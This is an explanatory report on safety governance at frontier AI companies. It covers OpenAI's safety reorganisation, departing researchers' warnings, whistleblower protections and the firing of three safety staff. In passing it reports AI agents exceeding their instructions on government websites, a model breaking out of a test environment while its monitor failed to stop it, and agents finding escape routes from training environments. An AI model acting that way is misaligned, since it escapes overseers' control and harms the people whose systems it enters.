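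Chen argued for embedding when he reorganised OpenAI's safety teams, saying he wanted safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He also told staff that much faster model training and much shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. A related argument is that colleagues may send warnings to a central safety department and then forget them. If safety is part of everyone's job, the engineer who finds a fault can fix it without waiting for another department.

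Critics answer that if safety is everyone's job, no one in particular is accountable for it. When a separate team makes a decision, regulators and colleagues know whom to question about it later. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to tell what it had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise and who was responsible. In 2024, a reader of Hyperdimensional objected that a company that could ignore its safety department could certainly ignore safety without one. Ball replied that there was little concrete evidence that OpenAI had trivialised safety.

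*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* argues that the reporting line matters more than how many people leave. If Jain wants another month of testing and the researchers don't, Glaese, who is responsible for both, has to decide. Any appeal goes to Chen, whose main job is research. Glaese previously led alignment work, so she may well side with Jain. But the arrangement depends on her judgement, and her successor could have different priorities.

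Both sides have a point, because "safety team" covers two kinds of work. People who build safeguards need to work closely on the model from early on, while people who judge whether those safeguards are good enough need protection from deadline pressure. The nuclear panel and the Columbia investigators both wanted independent units for this second reason. A company could embed the builders and keep the evaluators separate. Heidecke's organisation did both, including alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). OpenAI moved all of it under research, which gave the builders more influence but made the evaluators less independent.

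OpenAI's history doesn't show whether separate or embedded safety teams work better. Superalignment was a separate team with a famous leader and a public promise, but it still couldn't get enough chips. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to argue for more. After the merger in July 2026, OpenAI slowed Astra, interrupted its training and cancelled GPT-6.1, so embedding its safety staff didn't prevent it from holding models back. But the Hugging Face breach became public the same month, and the company might have been as cautious under any structure.

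## What do people who left say, and how much does it prove?

Many people who worked on those safety teams have explained publicly why they left, and in 2026 researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind did the same. Their statements are good evidence of conditions they saw firsthand, such as a shortage of chips or a rushed launch, but weaker evidence of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, which nobody can observe by working at one company.

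### Complaints about one company

Jan Leike made the best-known complaint in May 2024, when he resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team. In posts quoted by Lawfare, he said his team had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. According to Lawfare, the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's words don't establish that, because a company can take a risk seriously and still decide that other work needs the computing power more.

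Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI's governance team a month earlier. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), he said he had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI", meaning human-level AI. In June he told the New York Times that the company was racing recklessly to build AGI first. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest systems. Outsiders can't check whether Kokotajlo was right to lose trust. But he also told the newspaper about the GPT-4 test in India. Microsoft denied that claim and then conceded it, which is a reason to take his other factual claims seriously.

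Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a much vaguer letter. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his warning that "the world is in peril" and his remark that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He described pressure to set values aside, both in himself and within the organisation. His letter suggests that even staff at a company with a reputation for caution feel pressure to compromise, but he named no decision, deadline or product, and the peril he described went well beyond AI. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he hadn't been in charge of its broader safeguards.

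Zoë Hitzig's complaint that same week was easier to test. Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay about its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She didn't object to advertising in principle, and she expected the first advertisements to follow the company's rules. She worried that later ones might not, because, she wrote, the business would give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules". OpenAI says it labels its advertisements and doesn't let them influence ChatGPT's answers, but its current practice doesn't settle her prediction. If she is right, the rules should loosen as OpenAI comes to depend more on advertising revenue.

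Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2026, objected to its military work. Longer testing wouldn't resolve that objection, because a model can pass every test and still be used for a purpose its makers think is wrong. Google had already dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons or some kinds of surveillance in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments on national security.

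### Warnings about the whole race

Some warnings from people who left are about the whole industry, but readers can easily mistake them for accusations against one company. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024 after more than six years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. The Obsolete Newsletter explains that by "ready" he meant able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that being unready now did not necessarily mean being off course.

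Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, thought Brundage's departure raised serious questions about OpenAI's culture. Brundage's statement hardly supports that, since he left partly because he thought his research would have more effect from outside, and OpenAI offered to support it.

Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, and called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. Fortune (2025) presented his exit as part of an exodus of safety researchers from the company. Adler himself argued that no company had worked out how to align AGI, and that even one that wanted to be careful might face rivals that cut corners to catch up. This is the race model in ordinary language, and he gave no example of OpenAI cutting corners.

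Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026, after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his judgement that "neither company is acting responsibly". He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

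The leaders of both companies said some similar things that month. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that an all-out race makes no sense to anyone who understands how much is at risk (quoted in Willison, 2026). Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. But Nolan reports that on 28 August, ten days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

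Two team leaders still at Anthropic publicly backed part of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, said Coxon was right that staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

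Marks's explanation matters here because he still works under that pressure. He and Hubinger agreed with Coxon about how dangerous the technology is and what their colleagues believe, but neither clearly endorsed his verdict that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger's 10% is also an opinion, and his job gives him only limited help in forming it. A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, most of whom had no such job, found that the typical respondent gave 5% or 10% for similar outcomes, depending on the question's wording.

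### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson's *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, which The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026, is the most developed of these statements. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches.

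He criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's approach of releasing models in steps and using what goes wrong to improve safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He argued that these failures get larger as the systems become more capable.

Better safeguards might not be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. If each of 12 launches has a 5% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one is 46%. If the company halves the risk per launch, that chance is still 26%. And if more capable models make each failure ten times as harmful, the expected damage is five times what it was before.

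Robinson's main example was the Hugging Face breach. 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, adds a later example in its account of the essay, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. The defences failed again after OpenAI had tightened its security. The monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. If this was one of the most serious alerts, OpenAI exceeded its own 30-minute limit for handling them by two hours.

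One safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI companies to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He also wanted companies to develop a science of making models behave safely when nobody is watching, and to do this before building much more capable ones.

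OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He listed stronger security in test environments, more work with outside evaluators and earlier detection of worrying behaviour. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 had just shown that the pauses are real. But most of the improvements he listed were made after something went wrong, which is the habit Robinson was criticising. The reply that Bot Mutiny quotes doesn't dispute what Robinson said about his colleagues' experience.

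Robinson is most convincing on the pace of work. He conceded that perhaps he should have stayed to fight for change, but said he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider it. He oversaw the safety reports, so this is a first-hand account of launches taking time away from safety work. It also reflects badly on him, since he kept producing those reports. His account is weaker evidence of whether OpenAI's leaders would have refused a slower approach, because he says the staff rarely got as far as proposing one.

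### Is an AI company like a nuclear plant?

OpenAI gave its fullest defence of iterative deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company had once imagined AGI arriving in a sudden jump, and partly for that reason it held back the full GPT-2 model for nine months in 2019. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, a company learns how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt, and people get the benefits sooner.

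The flattering GPT-4o update illustrates the argument that companies learn from releasing models. OpenAI recognised the fault only after the full release, and it might have learned less from another six months in the laboratory. Pachocki also argues that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents, though he warned against letting this become "an excuse for recklessness".

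Learning from failures works only if a company notices them quickly and can recover from them. OpenAI noticed the flattering chatbot within a weekend. Its agents went beyond their instructions on government websites in the summer of 2026, and the public heard about it in late September. By early October, according to Bot Mutiny, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records for other unintended activity. That search is evidence for Robinson's claim that failures are growing. It also suggests that they are becoming harder to find, which is a bigger problem for trial and error than their size alone.

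However, his main example, the Hugging Face breach, doesn't count directly against releasing models in steps. It happened during an internal test, so slower public releases wouldn't have prevented it. The breach shows that OpenAI was also learning by trial and error inside its test environment, where it had expected containment to work.

The comparison with nuclear power also has limits. Reactor physics is understood well enough that designers can calculate much of what their fuel will do before they load it. Nobody can do this for a new model's abilities, so planning can't replace experiments to the same extent. On the other hand, a company can switch off a faulty model on its own servers within hours, whereas a reactor meltdown can't be reversed. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model, or if it has already broken into other people's computers.

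A more troubling difference is in how the layers of protection can fail. Suppose a plant has three barriers, each of which fails once in 100 emergencies. If they fail independently, all three fail together only once in a million emergencies. But a single configuration error can open several barriers at once, and a capable AI agent, unlike uranium, can search for gaps. When OpenAI sent its own agents to look for ways out of its training environment, they found many. So an AI company may need layers more than a nuclear plant does, while having less reason to trust the one-in-a-million figure.

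Robinson's contrast between the industries is also a little too neat, since nuclear power and aviation learned a lot from accidents. American nuclear operators set up a joint inspection body only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and they could learn from it because the damage was limited. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of its non-profit foundation in September 2026. Robinson's essay quotes his warning of a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, according to 华尔街见闻. OpenAI can reasonably keep learning from small failures in public use. If Christiano is right, it can't rely on learning from the loss of control of a highly capable model, because it may not get the chance to build a better version afterwards.

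### What witnesses said under oath

Three witnesses testified about OpenAI's safety culture in Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in spring 2026. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the AGI Readiness team, said the company's culture had shifted from research towards products. She had made a similar complaint when she left in late 2024, writing that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her, so she didn't invent it for the trial.

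Campbell also thought that xAI's approach to safety was worse than OpenAI's. Musk owns xAI, so this answer embarrassed him, although her first had helped his case. She was judging xAI from outside, but other outsiders had reached the same view. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a failing grade on governance, and the company had launched Grok 4 without publishing any safety results.

Tasha McCauley testified that OpenAI's board couldn't rely on what Altman told it, including whether a model needed a safety review. This is more basic than a complaint about priorities, because directors can't weigh safety against other goals if they have the wrong facts. McCauley had voted to fire Altman in 2023 and afterwards lost her board seat, so she had a reason to justify that vote. Mira Murati's testimony that Altman misrepresented legal advice supports McCauley's account, though Murati now runs a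 competing AI company.

Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team and become OpenAI's chief futurist, testified for the defence. He had worked on safety there for years and stayed when many colleagues left, so his account is a useful check on theirs. But he still worked for OpenAI, the defendant, and may have been reluctant to criticise it, just as people who left may be reluctant to praise it. He left within a few months, though that doesn't show he had changed his mind.

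Testifying under oath adds more credibility to claims about specific events than to opinions. McCauley and Murati described particular statements by Altman, and lying about those would be perjury, but a witness is unlikely to be prosecuted for a mistaken opinion about a company's culture.

### Who leaves, and who speaks

People who resign in protest aren't a random sample of the staff. By Olson's rough count, OpenAI had about 200 safety staff. If 95% of them were content and the other ten each left with a public letter over a year, a letter would appear about every five weeks. Newspaper readers would probably conclude that discontent was widespread at the company.

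Dean Ball thought Leike and his colleagues weren't credible narrators because they had "just lost an internal power struggle", as he put it in the comments on Hyperdimensional. Losing does give people a reason to describe the winners harshly. But safety staff would also lose if product work really were crowding them out, so readers can't tell from the loss which explanation is right.

Former employees' new jobs and finances can also affect what they say. Leike joined Anthropic, which gains when customers and researchers think OpenAI is careless. People who keep OpenAI shares have the opposite incentive, because criticism could make the shares less valuable. Until 2024, contracts that barred criticism silenced some people completely. Many others leave for ordinary reasons. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025*, at least seven OpenAI researchers moved to Meta's superintelligence lab in the summer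 of 2025, and a move to another frontier company is unlikely to be a protest against the AI race.

People who leave without a grievance get less attention. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that safety was a bigger part of the company than outsiders might guess, and that a large number of people worked on it. He saw more work on practical risks than on theoretical ones. This fits Leike's account quite well, because a company can expand its work on abusive users while it gives too few resources to a team that studies superintelligence.

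Employees who stay aren't necessarily content either. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter to ask for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. They were a minority of the staff, but too many to dismiss as people with a grudge. They asked for help with a problem all the companies share, so signing didn't mean accusing their own employer.

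Counting public warnings is a bad way to compare companies. xAI has reportedly had only two or three people on its safety team, so few people could resign from it in protest. OpenAI hired many people because they worried about AI, and some of them later said they were still worried.

### Weighing three statements

A statement deserves more weight if it is specific enough to be proved wrong, if the speaker saw what they describe, and if an independent source confirms it. It also gains weight if the speaker could be punished for lying or loses something by saying it. The table applies these tests to three of the statements.

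| Test | Leike: his team lacked computing power | Campbell: OpenAI shifted from research to products | Coxon: neither company acts responsibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Yes, though he gave no figures | Partly | No, it is a general judgement |
| First-hand | Yes | Yes, until 2024 | Yes, for both companies |
| Corroborated | Yes, by about half a dozen of Kahn's sources | Partly, by team closures and Robinson's account | Two current Anthropic leaders agree about the danger |
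| Under oath | No | Yes | No |
| Against interest | No, he soon joined a rival | Unclear | Probably, as he gave up a job at Anthropic shortly before its listing |

Leike's claim is the strongest of the three, even though he wasn't under oath and left for a competitor. OpenAI could have refuted him by publishing one figure, the team's share of its computing power, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Kahn's sources were close to the team and may have shared its grievances, but their accounts were detailed.

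Campbell's claim is probably true, but it proves less than Leike's and Robinson's accounts. A company that starts selling a product to hundreds of millions of people will naturally talk about products more. Showing that this harmed safety would require evidence of what the safety staff could no longer do. Leike and Robinson supplied that kind of detail.

Coxon's claim is the hardest to test, although he gave up the most to make it and has the most support from people still at the company. Anthropic's leaders accept much of his description, including the danger, the race and the belief that rivals would be less careful, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that a company with those beliefs should stay in the race. More testimony about life inside Anthropic won't resolve that disagreement, because the answer depends on what the other companies would do if Anthropic stopped, and its employees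 can't predict that any better than anyone else.

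## Can employees raise safety concerns without losing their jobs or shares?

Employees of frontier AI companies can criticise their employers with less risk to their shares than in early 2024, but they can still lose their jobs. Since January 2026, California has protected some of them when they report dangers to their superiors or the government. Employees who report the same dangers to a journalist or an outside tester have much less protection.

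### OpenAI's exit contracts

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a stake in the company that "vested", or became theirs, in stages as they stayed. In May 2024 Vox reported that people who left could lose units that had already vested. Under the company's documents, they had 60 days to sign a release of legal claims that included a non-disparagement agreement. The agreement barred those who signed it from criticising the company for life and from telling anyone it existed.

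OpenAI had a second way to put pressure on them. Its shares weren't publicly traded, so staff could cash in their units only at sales the company organised, and the documents let OpenAI decide who took part. A former employee could keep the units and still be unable to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units, that he hadn't known about the clause allowing it to, and that the clause embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature on them. He may have signed without reading closely. But the clause could silence people even if OpenAI never used it, so before May 2024 outsiders couldn't tell whether former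 employees were quiet because they were content or because they had signed.

Within days, OpenAI told former staff it wouldn't cancel their vested units, and released them from the non-disparagement agreement unless both sides had promised not to criticise each other. It removed the clause from its exit documents, and in June said former staff could join share sales on the same terms as current employees.

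Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024, one of its co-founders acknowledged that some had been unclear about whether signers could mention the agreements, and promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

That month, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. Senator Schatz and four colleagues then asked OpenAI to describe its policies against retaliation and say who received internal reports from staff.

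### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and asked AI companies for four promises:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay;
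- to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let staff criticise the company openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Companies would find the last promise hardest to make, because employees would decide whether the other routes had failed. The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should try it first.

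### Reporting a concern inside the company

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously. It also promised in its October 2024 policy that non-disparagement clauses wouldn't stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Google has a general helpline that takes anonymous reports. In its 2025 framework, xAI said only that employees could go to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, which might not cover a skipped test. The Future of Life Institute advised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to set up whistleblower policies and publicise them.

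The institute's reviewers gave the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable scores, but found that Meta undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. In the best-known case, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta went to arbitration, and within days the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book. Most of the book had nothing to do with testing AI models, but a safety researcher at Meta who is thinking of speaking publicly will probably pay more attention to her case than to the wording of the policy.

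Anonymity also protects employees less when few people know about the problem. If only four people know that a test used the wrong version of a model, a manager who reads an anonymous complaint about it can narrow down who wrote it to those four.

### Dangers that break no law

American whistleblower law developed one industry at a time, usually after a disaster. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis. No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers, and most of the existing laws protect people who report lawbreaking.

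Many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking any law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body that the model was dangerous. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee, because running a risky test isn't in itself a crime. Most states' laws have the same gap, though New York also protects people who report serious dangers to public health or safety.

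California partly closed the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025 and in effect since the start of 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes. The table compares SB 53 with European rules and the main federal proposal.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
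|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection for reports under the AI Act since August 2026 | Not law as of August 2026 |
| Who | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former staff, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security lapses; lawbreaking; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
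| To whom | Their superiors; colleagues with power to investigate; the state's attorney general; federal authorities | Their employer; public authorities; in limited cases, the public | Their employer; regulators; the Justice Department; Congress |

#### California

SB 53 sets a high threshold for reports about danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold, but it doesn't apply to reports that a company has broken SB 53 itself. The law also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee can report a breach of a framework without showing that it poses such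 a danger.

Vague frameworks weaken protection for whistleblowers, because an employee can't easily report a breach of a rule that leaves the decision to the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important actions, and that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

SB 53 also bars a company from using a non-disparagement agreement to stop its risk staff from making these reports to the attorney general, but the company can still try to enforce one against somebody who talks to a newspaper. The law wouldn't have protected Kokotajlo when he told the New York Times about the GPT-4 test in India.

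If a company punishes an employee who made a protected report, she can sue. She has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment, and the company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. This helps her a lot, since the company has most of the evidence about its motives.

#### Europe

The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 for people who work with AI developers to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. They can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with officials. Protection against retaliation for such reports began only in August 2026. EU law also protects people who go public, if they have already reported the problem to the authorities without result or reasonably believe that the danger is imminent. This is similar to the last promise in the "Right to Warn" letter. However, an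 engineer in San Francisco might struggle to use a European law against an American employer.

#### Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with bipartisan support. In Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the bill's sponsors argued that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discouraged staff from going to the government. The bill would fill the legal gap. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would need to act in good faith but wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double the pay they had lost, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

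PolicySoup's tracking page for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act lists the bill as still in committee. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The newspaper's sources said the company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also told CBS News that it had found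 a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

Each of the three gave a different account of the reason, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said the company told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
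- Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they hadn't.
- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

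A week later they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to the technology news site The Information or acting improperly in their dealings with METR. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access, and said the remaining staff were afraid to speak.

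OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It didn't give specific reasons. Its position on METR is also unclear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reported on 2 October that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates models. A week later, Forlini found that the company didn't link the firings to its communication with METR.

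Some evidence supports OpenAI's account. All three had posted about AI risk for weeks without losing their jobs. Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that it allowed him to say so. If the company had simply wanted to punish criticism, it could have punished many other outspoken employees. It may also have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing details about individuals.

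But the dismissals followed an investigation that had embarrassed OpenAI, and they removed the company's main technical contact with the investigators. They came within weeks of Altman's promise to give outside evaluators continuing access. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, its statements don't make clear what a colleague who works with METR should avoid doing, so that colleague's safest response is to tell METR less.

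OpenAI has had similar disputes before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher it fired in 2024, said the company told him that one reason was his warning to the board about poor security (Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*). OpenAI said his warning wasn't why he had to leave, and alleged that he had shared a document containing sensitive information, which he denied. In January 2026, OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed ChatGPT's adult mode, over an unrelated accusation of discrimination, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

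### Protecting secrets while allowing warnings

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. Details of how a model escaped a test environment could help attackers, and a description of a training method could save a rival months of work. A company that can't stop employees from sending out files can't protect its model weights, and the theft of a dangerous model would itself be a safety disaster.

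But a warning without details is hard to check. METR can do little with a general complaint that OpenAI's monitoring is weak. It needs to know which alerts failed, on which model and for how long, and those facts are likely to be confidential.

Strict secrecy rules also make it easy to punish people selectively. Suppose 30 employees sometimes forget to get approval before sending files to outside testers. If the company fires three of them, it can truthfully say that they broke its rules, even if it picked them because they were troublesome. To find out whether that happened at OpenAI, an investigator would need the written rules, the agreement with METR and the messages, and would have to check whether others who did the same kept their jobs.

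Since 2016, American trade-secret law has partly addressed this problem by letting people disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report suspected lawbreaking. But an outside evaluator such as METR isn't a government official, and SB 53 doesn't list evaluators among those who can receive protected reports. If OpenAI did fire Korbak over his conversations with METR, those conversations fell outside both protections.

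Amodei's proposal to give evaluators access similar to an employee's would reduce the problem. If METR's staff could read the monitoring records themselves, no employee would have to decide what to send them.

### An engineer who thinks a test was cut short

Suppose that on 18 May, two weeks before Heron's launch, an engineer in California discovers that the biology team used the April version of the model in its trial with novices. The company's published framework promises to test the final version.

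| She tells | Protection against retaliation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | California law | The manager may have the same deadline |
| An anonymous hotline | Her anonymity, plus company policy | Directors may not hear until after the launch |
| California's attorney general | California law | The state doesn't approve launches in advance |
| The EU's AI Office | Doubtful for someone working in California | Officials are unlikely to act within two weeks |
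| An outside evaluator | Whatever the company's contract with the evaluator allows | The company may say she shared secrets |
| A journalist | Very little | She could lose her job and face a lawsuit |

Her position is fairly strong in the first and third cases because the company seems to have broken its framework and therefore violated SB 53. Even if assessing risk isn't part of her job, an older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a superior or the government. She can be wrong, as long as she reasonably believes the company broke the law.

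California's SB 53 requires large developers to give their risk staff an anonymous way to report concerns, to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and to tell directors about reports at least once a quarter. That is too slow for a concern about a launch only weeks away. A report made on 18 May could reach the board in July, a month after a June launch. An employee in that position would do better to tell a director directly, if the company's policy allows it.

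Suppose instead that the framework only commits the company to testing models "as appropriate". The company probably hasn't broken the law, so SB 53 protects her only if her job includes assessing or managing risk and she has reasonable cause to believe that Heron poses a catastrophic danger. But she doesn't know whether Heron is dangerous, because the missing trial was meant to test that. The federal bill would set a lower bar, though she would still need to point to a specific danger. Companies could solve this by naming the tests they must complete before a launch. An employee could then report a missing test without guessing its result.

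## Do boards and ownership structures protect safety from investors?

A board can have full legal control of an AI company and still be unable to enforce its decisions. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but it had to take him back within five days because the staff and Microsoft could have continued the work without the board. OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted new protections against pressure from investors, but no serious public dispute has tested them.

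### Founders who can ignore investors

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. Shareholders who want faster launches can vote for directors who support them. But outside investors have little say at Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the developer of Grok.

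Because nobody could outvote them, these founders could hold back a dangerous model even if investors objected, or launch one even if their safety staff did. So limiting investors' power helps safety only if the people in control care about it and hear about problems in time.

For years after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders sought greater independence, including a legal structure like a non-profit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, according to CNBC.

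### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and left the non-profit's board in charge. In the company's documents, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft committed about $13 billion and got no vote on the board.

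Tasha McCauley, who joined OpenAI's board in 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the company's structure because it was meant to resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed, The Mendocino Voice reports.

By 2023 several OpenAI directors were dissatisfied with the company's leaders. Helen Toner, a former director, said in a May 2024 podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

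Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had similar worries and took them to Toner. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Sutskever confirmed under oath writing a 2023 memo to the board. It accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another.

### Five days in November 2023

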